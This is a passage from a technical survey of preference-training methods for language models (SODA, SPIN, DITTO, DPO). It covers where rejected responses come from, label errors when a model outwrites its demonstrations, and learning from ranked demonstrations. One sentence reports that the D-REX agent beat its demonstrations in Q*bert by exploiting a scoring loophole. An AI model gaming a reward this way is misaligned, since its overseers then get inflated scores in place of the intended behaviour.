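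$$L_{\text{SODA}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{y_T \sim \pi_T,\; y_0 \sim \pi_0}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_T \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_0 \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original student and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ the fine-tuned one. In SPIN, the rejected responses have no average effect on the first step, because they come from the policy that training starts from. In SODA they come from an older policy, so they push the student away from its former habits from the beginning.

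The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the prompts came from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o scored each answer alongside one of its own, and a result of 50 means the two scored equally.

| Student | Original | SFT | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 51.8 |

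SODA beat SFT for every student and trained about ten times faster than an adversarial method with similar scores. But this measure probably barely separates good models, since GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7, about the same as an 8-billion-parameter student and within eight points of an untrained 3-billion-parameter model. The SFT scores also come from an earlier paper, so small differences in how the two teams ran the evaluation could account for part of SODA's lead.

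Both 3-billion-parameter students scored lower when the rejected responses came from another model instead of from themselves. When the students swapped rejected responses, Qwen's score fell from 49.2 to 48.0 and Llama's from 49.1 to 48.2. With deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini as the rejected responses, the scores were 47.7 and 46.9, about the same as or worse than SFT alone. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that a student learns most from its own faults because DPO then lowers the probability of text it would actually write.

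Resampling the student's answers lowered the scores to 48.5 and 48.1 when done after 100 steps, and to 47.8 and 47.4 when done after 200. According to the SODA paper, the scores fell because the student's answers had become nearly as good as the teacher's, so the pairs offered less contrast. In DITTO, by contrast, fresh samples were among the most valuable parts of the method.

A result from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, suggests another reason. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed, the rejected ones always come from the current policy, and $\beta$ is small. Then

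$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \Big[ L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big]$$

This follows from approximating the DPO weight $\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$ by $\frac12 - \frac14 \Delta_\theta$. The constant term gives the SFT gradient, because the rejected responses' contributions average to zero. The linear term mainly pulls the model towards the reference policy. The earlier result about the first step therefore holds throughout training, as long as the gaps stay small. If resampling moves SODA towards this case, its advantage over SFT should disappear. Consistent with this, both students were within 0.3 points of their SFT scores after the later resampling.

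### Smaller models as the source of rejected responses

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that the advice to use the student's own answers failed on tasks with checkable results. The students were the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each first learned from GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming problems from KoDCode, a collection in which every problem comes with unit tests, and then trained with DPO on 24,248 other problems. Every chosen solution was a GPT-4o answer that passed the tests, and every rejected one failed at least one test, so no pair was mislabeled.

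For each student, the researchers varied only the source of the rejected solutions, which was the student after SFT, the original student, or a smaller, unmodified Qwen2.5 model. As a further control, they gave each student more SFT on the chosen solutions alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 5,000 new problems, averaged over four random samples per problem.

| Student | First SFT | More SFT | DPO, own answers after SFT | DPO, own original answers | DPO, best smaller model |
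|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 67.5 |

For three of the four students, DPO with the student's own answers as the rejected responses performed worse than the same amount of training on the chosen solutions alone. For the 7B and 14B students, it also reversed part of the gain from the first round of SFT. Taking the rejected solutions from a smaller Qwen model worked better than using either version of the student's own answers in all 18 combinations. The best size for the smaller model ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with no clear pattern, and Llama models also worked. Generating the rejected solutions with a smaller model took between 0.9% and 50.1% of the computation needed with the original student.

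The advantage is much smaller when the student always picks its most likely next token instead of sampling. For the 7B student, the 0.5B model's solutions then led the student's original ones by 1.6 points, down from 3.9. The 72B student solved 68.3% with its own original answers as the rejected responses and between 68.1% and 68.6% with those of smaller models. So at 72B, the smaller models' answers made the student's random samples more reliable but made little difference when it picked the most likely tokens.

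There were exceptions outside KoDCode too. On a set of four other programming benchmarks, the 32B student did better with its own original answers (53.9%) than with those of the 0.5B model (52.8%) or the 1.5B model (53.5%). In a parallel experiment on mathematics, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, the 72B student scored 91.8% on the MATH-500 test with its own answers. Of the four smaller Qwen models, only the 32B gave a better result.

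### A feature model of rejected responses

Why would another model's mistakes be more useful than the student's own? *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* analyses a simplified version of DPO in which each response has a fixed vector of features $\phi(x, y)$ and training changes only a vector of weights $v$, which starts at zero:

$$\pi_v(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{v^\top \phi(x, y)}$$

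The gap in implicit reward is then $\beta v^\top \delta$, where $\delta = \phi(x, y_w) - \phi(x, y_l)$, so features that both responses share cancel out. The first step moves $v$ in the direction of the average $\delta$.

The paper gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. The first feature is 1 for code that picks the maximum and −1 for code that picks the minimum. The second is 1 for code that wrongly returns zero when all the numbers are negative.

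| Rejected response | Features | Difference from the correct answer, $(1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the minimum | $(-1, 0)$ | $(2, 0)$ |
| Returns the maximum, but never less than zero | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, -1)$ |
| Text unrelated to the task | $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |

The near miss in the second row already chooses the maximum, so training on it doesn't teach the student to do that and only discourages the error about zero. A weak model gets more of the problem wrong than a strong student, whose failures are often near misses.

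To turn this into a prediction, let $u$ be the direction in which a small change to $v$ would most improve the student's results. Each rejected response gets a transfer score, which measures how much further the first step moves along $u$ if that response replaces one from a comparison source. Let $a$ be the average size of these scores and $c$ the share of the total that comes from negative ones. Then the gain in performance over the comparison source, after training with total step size $\tau$, is at least

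$$\frac{\beta \tau \lVert u \rVert}{2}\, a\,(1 - 2c) - E$$

where the error $E$ grows with $\tau^2$. With small enough steps, a source beats the comparison source whenever less than half of its movement is in the wrong direction.

Nobody can measure $a$ or $c$ directly, so a developer can't use the bound to choose a source. The example doesn't show which source is better either, because a student that can already distinguish the maximum from the minimum would learn more from the near miss. The SODA paper makes this argument for using the student's own answers.

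The model does imply that a mixture of two sources should have the weighted average of their net effects, $a(1 - 2c)$. The researchers tested whether performance would rise steadily as they replaced the 14B student's own original answers with those of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

| Share from the 1B model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59.73% | 61.58% | 62.04% | 62.67% | 63.28% |

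Accuracy rose at every step, though more than half of the gain came with the first quarter. The bound sets only a minimum for performance, so accuracy doesn't have to rise linearly.

### Reassigned, shuffled and meaningless code

A rejected solution could help because it contains a specific error, because it looks like code from a weak model, or just because DPO needs some response to make less likely. To separate these explanations, the researchers took the best smaller model for each student and damaged its solutions in stages. First they moved each solution to a different problem, renamed its main function to match, and checked that it failed the new problem's tests. Then they also shuffled the code tokens, which kept the code's vocabulary but left no working program. Finally, they replaced the solutions with gibberish of the same length.

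| Student | More SFT, nothing rejected | Gibberish | Shuffled | Reassigned | Original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.30 | 57.37 | 57.90 | 58.65 | 58.53 |
| 14B | 60.89 | 60.92 | 61.65 | 61.97 | 62.63 |
| 32B | 64.50 | 64.52 | 65.20 | 65.25 | 65.53 |
| 72B | 65.00 | 65.24 | 65.69 | 66.36 | 67.53 |

Gibberish added almost nothing to SFT except for the 7B student. Solutions to the wrong problem gave much of the benefit of correctly paired ones, and all of it for the 7B student. Even shuffled code beat gibberish at all four sizes, by 0.45 to 0.73 points. These differences are small but consistent, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Much of the gain must therefore come from something general about the smaller model's code, which the experiment doesn't identify, rather than from showing the student what is wrong with a particular solution.

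The paper suggests that useful rejected solutions look like code but are improbable under the reference policy. The researchers tested this by drawing eight solutions per problem from one source and picking either a probable or an improbable one, matched for length and share of tests passed. With all five sources, the improbable solutions gave better results than the probable ones, by 0.45 to 1.26 points.

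This can't be the main reason smaller models do better, though. Improbable answers picked from the original 14B model had an average log-probability of −0.363 per token, the same as randomly picked answers from the 3B model. The 14B student scored 59.9% with the 14B model's answers and 62.9% with the 3B model's, a difference that probability under the reference policy doesn't explain.

### From verified code to open-ended writing

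SODA's students learned more from their own answers than from another model's on chat, while the other paper found the opposite on code. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the SODA experiments never tried a smaller model from the student's own family. But both papers tried models from another family, and those models' answers worked worse than the student's own on chat and better on code.

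Tests verified every label in the code experiments, but no test can show that the teacher's response is better when the task is to write an email or an essay. In that respect, a small model should be a safer source of rejected responses than the student, because it will less often write something better than the teacher's response.

The drawback is that small models also differ from large ones in ways unrelated to quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained six models on pairs that always ranked Qwen3-4B's answer above Qwen3-0.6B's. Three got worse, and the others stayed level or improved much less than they did on a standard dataset in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. All six improved on the standard dataset. For another model, OLMo2-1B, the judged data raised the average on four benchmarks by 4.8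 points, while data from several fixed model pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. Curci and colleagues attribute the weaker results from fixed pairs to stylistic shortcuts that reveal which model wrote a response.

Their benchmarks included mathematics and programming, so the subject matter alone doesn't explain why labelling by origin worked so much better on KoDCode. Verification or the round of SFT on the teacher's answers before DPO may matter more.

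A small model seems a poor source of rejected responses when the goal is to match a person's own writing. A student model learning to write someone's emails has to lose its stock phrases, which appear in its own drafts. A 1-billion-parameter model would supply clumsy sentences that the student wasn't going to write anyway. The shuffled-code result casts some doubt on this argument, because by the same reasoning scrambled solutions to other problems should also have been useless.

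### The chosen response or the contrast?

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most in DPO, and that of the rejected response much less. They started from Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had been through SFT, and gave each prompt five answers ranked by a reward model. They then fixed one side of each pair and varied the other. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for one of their two datasets, UltraFeedback:

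| Fixed response | Varied response, from worse to better | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer chosen | Rejected: worst, low, medium, high | 36.5%, 34.5%, 34.2%, 33.6% |
| Worst answer rejected | Chosen: low, medium, high, best | 25.8%, 26.7%, 30.9%, 36.5% |

Changing the chosen answer moved the win rate by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 points for changing the rejected one. Pan and colleagues also compared SFT on the best answers with DPO that paired the same answers with fresh samples from the student. DPO's win rate was slightly higher on both datasets, at 37.6% versus 35.8% on UltraFeedback and 19.0% versus 18.7% on the other. These small differences fit their approximation well.

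On KoDCode, however, changing only the rejected solutions moved the 7B student's accuracy from 52.7% to 58.5%. The two findings are compatible because Pan and colleagues varied the score of the rejected answer, while the KoDCode experiments varied its source and always used incorrect answers. The chosen KoDCode solutions had also passed their tests, which left less room to improve them. Pan and colleagues' mathematics result supports some caution about their general claim, because accuracy on GSM8K with UltraFeedback stayed between 78.6% and 80.8% whether they varied the chosen or the rejected answers.

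*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, gives a clearer case where contrast with rejected responses was essential. SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B made the model worse on every task, but DPO that ranked the same answers above those of Qwen3-0.6B produced strong gains in mathematics and code. The report conjectures that the chosen answers were no better than data the model had already learned from. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) studies pairs in which both responses come from weak models. So a better teacher helps more than better rejected responses while the student can still learn by imitating the teacher, and contrast becomes more important once it can't.

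### Reusing the teacher's mistakes

A teacher's own errors can also serve as rejected responses. Developers often train a reasoning model by having it attempt each problem many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. They usually discard these attempts, then use the trained model as a teacher and have it write new solutions for the student. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) keep the original attempts.

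Their recipe runs SFT on problems that the teacher always solved, then DPO on problems that it solved only sometimes, with a correct attempt as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected. From each group of attempts, they pick the ones to which the teacher assigned the highest probability. Both responses come from the teacher, so the label depends on a check of the answer, and training can't reward the student for recognising who wrote a response. Training could still reward other differences between the responses, since the attempts come from different stages of the teacher's training.

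The experiments used five student models with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters for mathematics and four of them for programming. Compared with SFT on newly generated solutions, the recipe was 0.37 points worse on average in mathematics and 0.89 points better in programming. For one of the mathematics teachers, the recipe avoided generating 58.3 million tokens. SFT on randomly chosen correct attempts was 1.95 points worse than the standard method in mathematics and 4.44 points worse in programming, so the selection and the second stage matter. Each result comes from a single training run.

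### When the teacher is too far ahead

The further the teacher is ahead of the student, the more reliable the preference label is, but the teacher's answers may also be harder to learn from. Zhang and colleagues tried 1.5B, 7B and 32B teachers for a student with 0.5 billion parameters, and the 7B teacher gave the best results.

The models' AlpacaEval scores allow a rough estimate of how many labels were wrong. Against the same opponent, the student scored 37.8%, the 1.5B teacher 65.5%, the 7B teacher 93.1% and the 32B teacher 95.5%. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the student's answer would be better than the 1.5B teacher's in about 24% of pairs, the 7B teacher's in 4% and the 32B teacher's in 3%. Since moving from 7B to 32B removes hardly any more false labels, even a slight increase in difficulty could outweigh the benefit.

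The SODA paper assumes that the teacher's answers are better than the student's, but warns that this may not hold for students of 72 billion parameters or more, whose answers could rival the teacher's. Verifying answers avoids that problem, and the 72B student in the KoDCode experiments kept improving.

The mathematics experiment in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* contains a sign of difficulty at the lower end. All four students learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and the weakest gained least on AIME, a hard competition for school students:

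| Student | Before | After SFT on the teacher's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| 14B | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| 32B | 13.8% | 29.2% |
| 72B | 15.8% | 37.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.9%. The test has only 60 problems, so the individual figures are noisy, but the trend is large. The trend doesn't prove that the 7B student would have done better with a weaker teacher, since a small model might gain little on such problems from any teacher.

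DPO is particularly weak when the student finds the teacher's responses very unlikely, because it rewards relative changes in probability. Suppose the student gives a teacher's 500-token solution a log-probability of −1,000, or about 13.5% per token. If training raises this to −960 and leaves the rejected response's probability unchanged, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit reward gap is 4 and the pair's gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018. The pair now has little further effect on training, yet the probability per token is still only 14.7%, and the student will practically never write anything like that solution.

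Tiwari and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. DPO without SFT did worse than SFT for the students that gave the teacher's correct solutions the lowest probability. Gemma-2-2B was the clearest case. After DPO alone, it scored 4.3% on MATH-500, close to its original accuracy, but with a round of SFT before DPO it scored 17.1%. For three students that already gave those solutions fairly high probability, adding SFT first raised or lowered the score by at most three points.

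A developer with a very strong teacher can also choose among its answers. Tiwari and colleagues selected the correct solutions to which Gemma, the student, assigned the highest probability. SFT on those alone beat their full recipe by 4.7 points with one teacher and 1.1 with another. This requires scoring every stored solution with the student, but it doesn't need a weaker teacher or rejected responses.

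## What happens when the model already writes better than its demonstrations?

When the model writes better than its demonstrations, the method still labels the demonstration in each pair as preferred, because the label depends only on where the responses came from. Training then mostly raises the probability of worse responses and lowers the probability of better ones.

Suppose every response is either good or bad, and the demonstrator writes good ones 70% of the time and the model 90%. If one response is drawn independently from each, both are good or both are bad in 66% of pairs. Only the demonstration is good in 7%, and only the model's sample is good in 27%. So when the two differ in quality, the label that prefers the demonstration is wrong about four times in five.

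Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would also lower this model's share of good responses, to 70% if it reached its optimum. A preference loss can lower it further. The table shows the share after one exact SPIN update.

| Model's share before | After, $\beta = 1$ | After, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 70% | 38% |

When $\beta$ is small, the exact update exaggerates the difference between demonstrator and model, whichever is better. A model that was weaker than the demonstrator becomes stronger than it, while one that was already stronger becomes much weaker. Real training usually stops well short of the exact update, but it starts in the same direction.

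*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* directly tests reversed labels. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a weaker 3B Llama model answer the same 50,000 prompts, then used DPO to train the 8B model to prefer the weaker model's answers to its own. Its average on eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 63.2. When they swapped the labels, it rose to 64.3 instead. These changes are small enough that chance could explain part of them, but both are in the expected direction.

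### Why corrections for random errors don't help

Some preference losses allow for wrong labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that labels flip at random at a rate $\varepsilon$ below one half, and proposes a loss that removes the effect of the flips on average. To see how this can work, let $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ be the DPO loss on a pair, and look for a corrected loss $\tilde\ell$ whose average over flipped and unflipped labels equals the original:

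$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tilde\ell(\Delta) = \ell(\Delta) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\Delta$$

The extra term pushes the chosen and rejected responses further apart. This makes sense for random flips, which make preferences look weaker than they are. If 20% of labels flip and the observed split is 70–30, the true split is 83–17. The paper proves that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of policy parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. More data can therefore make up for the noise.

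On constructed pairs, the same correction would make the problem worse. At the 24% error rate of the earlier normal example, it nearly doubles the initial push towards the demonstration, from 0.5 to 0.96, and the push never falls below 0.46 however wide the gap becomes. Label smoothing is more cautious. It puts a weight of $\varepsilon$ on the opposite label, so the loss on a pair is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or about 1.15 for a 24% error rate. Smoothing limits the damage but still favours the demonstration in every pair.

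Both corrections fail because the errors depend on content. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong. If the errors are random, 70% of labels are right on every kind of prompt, and with enough data the model learns the correct preference. But suppose the demonstrator writes better prose than the model and worse arithmetic, and 30% of prompts need arithmetic. Then every arithmetic label is wrong, and more data only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. The demonstration is labeled as preferred in every pair in both cases, so finding the errors requires some other evidence about quality.

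### An audit of human translations

Xu and colleagues looked for such evidence in machine translation before they developed contrastive preference optimization. They used FLORES-200, which has 2,009 sentences for each language pair, and covered translation between English and five languages: German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. Two automatic metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored each translation against the source sentence, without a reference. The table shows how often a model's translation outscored the human reference.

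| Model | Direction | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | Into English | 73.24% | 60.17% |
| GPT-4 | Into English | 79.43% | 54.25% |
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | Out of English | 42.15% | 35.46% |
| GPT-4 | Out of English | 49.13% | 38.09% |

Each direction has 10,045 sentences. If a developer paired each reference with ALMA's output and always preferred the reference, these would be the numbers of wrong labels:

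| Direction | By KIWI-XXL | By XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Into English | 7,357 | 6,044 |
| Out of English | 4,234 | 3,562 |
| Both | 11,591 (58%) | 9,606 (48%) |

Overall, labeling the human reference as preferred is about as accurate as tossing a coin. Even in translation from English, where the references score higher on average on both metrics, more than a third of the labels are wrong.

The result for translation into English needs some care because FLORES-200 was built by having people translate English sentences into the other languages. The English "reference" is therefore the original text, and the foreign "source" is its translation. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the English reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", while the Chinese identifies the CEP as Haiti's provisional electoral council. Xu and colleagues call the reference flawed because it leaves this out,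 but the translator probably added it. The English sentence is still a poor demonstration of how to translate the Chinese. A demonstration can therefore be worse than a model sample because of how the dataset was assembled, even if the people who wrote it were competent.

ALMA's lead over the references was smaller on test sets from the WMT translation competitions. For translation into English, it was 1.4 points on KIWI-XXL and 1.0 on XCOMET, compared with 3.0 and 3.9 on FLORES-200. Most of the WMT lead came from German. For Czech and Chinese, the references scored higher than ALMA's translations on XCOMET.

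All these figures depend on the metrics, which belong to the same family and still disagree on at least 13% of ALMA's translations into English. Xu and colleagues checked for bias by choosing training pairs with a single metric and by scoring their trained model with BLEURT, a metric from outside the family. The model improved on BLEURT too. They also argue that the scores must be hard to game, because DPO and SFT on the same pairs failed to raise them. This argument is weaker, because a more effective method might game the scores where DPO and SFT failed.

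Their human raters compared translations from the model before and after training, so no person judged whether a model's translation was better than the reference. The raters gave the before and after translations the same score 40% of the time. If references and model translations are often that close in quality, many of the wrong labels may concern differences that readers wouldn't care about.

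In other kinds of writing, whether the human text is better depends on the task and the model's training. In the literary imitation study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the label "human wins" was mostly right until GPT-4o was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, which made it mostly wrong.

People keep an advantage where the task depends on something only they know. For example, a doctoral student might email Ana to ask her to look at section 3 because the student trusts that part least. A more capable model would write a smoother email, but it couldn't know which section worried the student.

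### Can a model surpass its demonstrator?

Chen and colleagues say that SPIN's fixed target distribution "inherently imposes a ceiling" on performance, and suggest letting the target change during training. The ceiling applies to the policy SPIN settles on, but a single update can overshoot it. In the first table, one update took the 50% model to 84%. A second exact update at the same $\beta$ would take it back to 50%.

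Shaikh and colleagues are more optimistic about DITTO. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises it. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that DITTO produces and $\bar r_E$ the average reward of the demonstrations. Their Lemma 3.1 guarantees that $\hat\pi$ beats the demonstrations on average if

$$J(\pi^*) - \bar r_E \;>\; \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

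The left side is the room for improvement that the demonstrations leave. The right side is small or negative if the trained policy is closer to the best policy than to the reference policy.

The proof rests on the identity $J(\hat\pi) = J(\pi^*) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Writing out $J(\hat\pi)$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] = J(\pi^*) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

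The lemma's condition is that the right-hand side exceeds $\bar r_E$, which restates the conclusion. The lemma holds for any policy, regardless of how it was trained. It shows what surpassing the demonstrator would require but gives no reason to expect that DITTO does so.

A model that writes better than its demonstrator is also hard to reconcile with DITTO's labels. Shaikh and colleagues define the demonstrator as the policy with the highest expected reward, so no model can do better on average, though one could beat an unlucky set of demonstrations. If a model trained with DITTO did surpass a real person, the pairs ranking that person's demonstrations above the model's new samples would be wrong on average from then on.

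They adapted the lemma from a theorem by Brown and colleagues, which is more informative because it includes the error in the learned reward. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The policy is then certain to beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy by more than

$$\epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert \epsilon \rVert_\infty}{1 - \gamma}$$

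where $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the policy's behaviour is from the best, $\lVert \epsilon \rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and $\gamma$ discounts future reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of just 0.01 adds 2 to the required shortfall. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the demonstrator is poor and the learned reward is accurate.

### Learning from ranked failures

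The best evidence that a learner can surpass its demonstrator comes from games and simulated robots. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX fits a reward function that gives higher-ranked demonstrations a higher total reward, then uses reinforcement learning to maximise that reward.

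T-REX was trained on eight Atari games, using 12 runs by partly trained agents as demonstrations for each. It beat the best demonstration in seven games and scored more than twice as much in four of them. In Breakout, it scored 221 and the best demonstration scored 32. These results are the best of three training runs for each game, and even so T-REX scored zero in Hero. When novice human players provided the demonstrations, T-REX clearly beat the best human run in three of five games.

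T-REX also tolerated ranking errors in up to about 15% of pairs on a simulated hopping robot. These errors came from swapping neighbours in the ranking, though, so they mostly affected runs of similar quality. When crowdworkers ranked the Atari runs, their labels were between 63% and 88% accurate, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

The follow-up method, D-REX, ranks runs by how much noise they contain instead of asking people to rank them. Brown and colleagues found that it beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In Q\*bert, it did so by exploiting a loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

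Both methods rank only existing behaviour and never label the new policy as worse than the demonstrator, so their rankings stay true after the policy outperforms every run in the data. SPIN and DITTO keep ranking the model's newest samples below the demonstrations, so their labels become less accurate as the model improves.

### Two weak responses can improve a stronger model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* similarly proposes that a preference pair can improve a language model even if both responses are worse than what the model already writes, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one.

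DPO can teach a model the direction in which preferred responses differ from rejected ones, and the model can follow that direction far past anything in the data. This can let a model surpass its examples, but it can also turn a harmless preference into absurd results. In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 bold headings per response before this training. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO that ranked three headings above two raised it to 81.1, as the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings in both responses barely changed it.

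The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model already trained with SFT. The researchers used DPO to train it to prefer a small model's answers over an even smaller model's, then measured its average score on 11 benchmarks.

| Pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
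| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

Data from two small models performed as well as the original data, even though the original used answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The small-model labels were based on model size alone, and they matched GPT-4o's judgments on 80.5% of the best-performing pairs. Replacing them with GPT-4o's own labels lowered the average only from 63.4 to 62.9, so an error rate of around 20% did little harm.

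However, the 1.5B Qwen model, though weaker overall, scored 41.6 on MATH, well above Tülu's 31.2, and MATH accounted for more than a third of Tülu's gain from its answers. GSM8K is better evidence that Tülu went beyond its examples, because Tülu improved from 76.0 to 79.8 even though the 1.5B model scored only 66.2.

Imitating weak answers can make a model worse. In one experiment, researchers removed the stronger models' responses from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same responses and the rejected ones they were paired with raised it to 64.5. Adding a supervised term is therefore risky when demonstrations are weak, because it pulls the model towards their level.

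The paper also explains the effect with a simple classifier, in which the true rule and every model are directions in space. The smaller a model's angle to the true rule, the more accurate it is. For example, if the true rule is $(1, 0, 0)$, a student at $(0.9, 0.44, 0)$ is right 85.6% of the time. The better teacher, at $(0.5, 0, 0.87)$, is right 66.7% of the time, and the worse one, at $(0.3, 0, 0.95)$, is right 59.7% of the time. Subtracting the worse teacher from the better one gives about $(0.2, 0, -0.09)$, which points mostly towards the true rule because the teachers' shared errors cancel.

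| Student moves towards | Best accuracy on the way | Accuracy if training never stops |
|---|---|---|
| The better teacher | 86.1% | 66.7% |
| The difference between the teachers | 90.0% | 86.8% |

This example is a favourable one, because the student's error lies in a different direction from the teachers' errors. In general, the theorem requires that

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, \langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r \rangle > 0$$

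Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles between the true rule and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The vectors $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are their errors, meaning the parts of the three unit-length directions that are perpendicular to the true rule. A gap between the teachers makes the first term helpful, however poor both are. The second term is harmful if the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the worse one does. The paper argues that this is rarely serious in high dimensions, where unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular. Errors may be less independent in language models that learned from much the same text.

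These results are consistent with SPIN's ceiling. Imitation brings a model to the level of its demonstrations, so a model that already writes better than them gets worse. A preference loss moves the model along the difference between chosen and rejected responses, which can point towards better writing even when both responses are poor. But if the chosen response is a demonstration and the rejected one is a better response from the model, the difference points towards worse writing.

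Preference training can still make a model worse even when the preferred response is the better one. Training Tülu to prefer a 72B Qwen model's answers over those of a 32B or 14B one made it worse, and the log-probabilities of both responses fell during training. The researchers suspect that when both responses are much better than the student model's own, DPO suppresses good behaviour. Curci and colleagues' later failures with fixed pairs of models also suggest that the effect depends on the student and the data.

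### Repairing the labels

The most direct remedy is to score every candidate regardless of its source. Xu and colleagues did this when they built training pairs from the reference, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's. References made up between 17% and 27% of the translations in the resulting data, depending on the language, which is less than the third an even split would give. Leaving out ALMA's translations hurt translation from English most, and leaving out GPT-4's hurt translation into English most.

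A developer can also drop suspicious pairs. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) does this at the start of every pass through the data. The current model writes a new response to each prompt, and a reward model scores it against the chosen response. If the new response scores higher, the method permanently removes the pair from the dataset.

One test of filtering used a dialogue dataset in which a quarter of the responses were the originals and a language model had generated the rest. GPT-4o compared a 2.8-billion-parameter model's answers with those the same model gave before preference training. Filtering raised the win rate from 54.3% to 62.8% on helpfulness and from 89.1% to 94.4% on harmlessness. In another test, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data of mixed quality did about as well as one trained with plain DPO on high-quality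 data. All the models were small, and a reward model had labeled the pairs, so these results don't directly show how well filtering works on constructed pairs.

Relabelling should work better than filtering when the model writes much better than its demonstrations. In the opening example, 34 of every 100 pairs contain one good and one bad response. The table shows the number of right and wrong labels among these pairs, with a perfect scorer and with one that picks the better response 80% of the time.

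| Treatment | Perfect scorer: right, wrong | 80% accurate: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | 7, 27 | 7, 27 |
| Drop pairs where the sample scores higher | 7, 0 | 5.6, 5.4 |
| Relabel by score | 34, 0 | 27.2, 6.8 |

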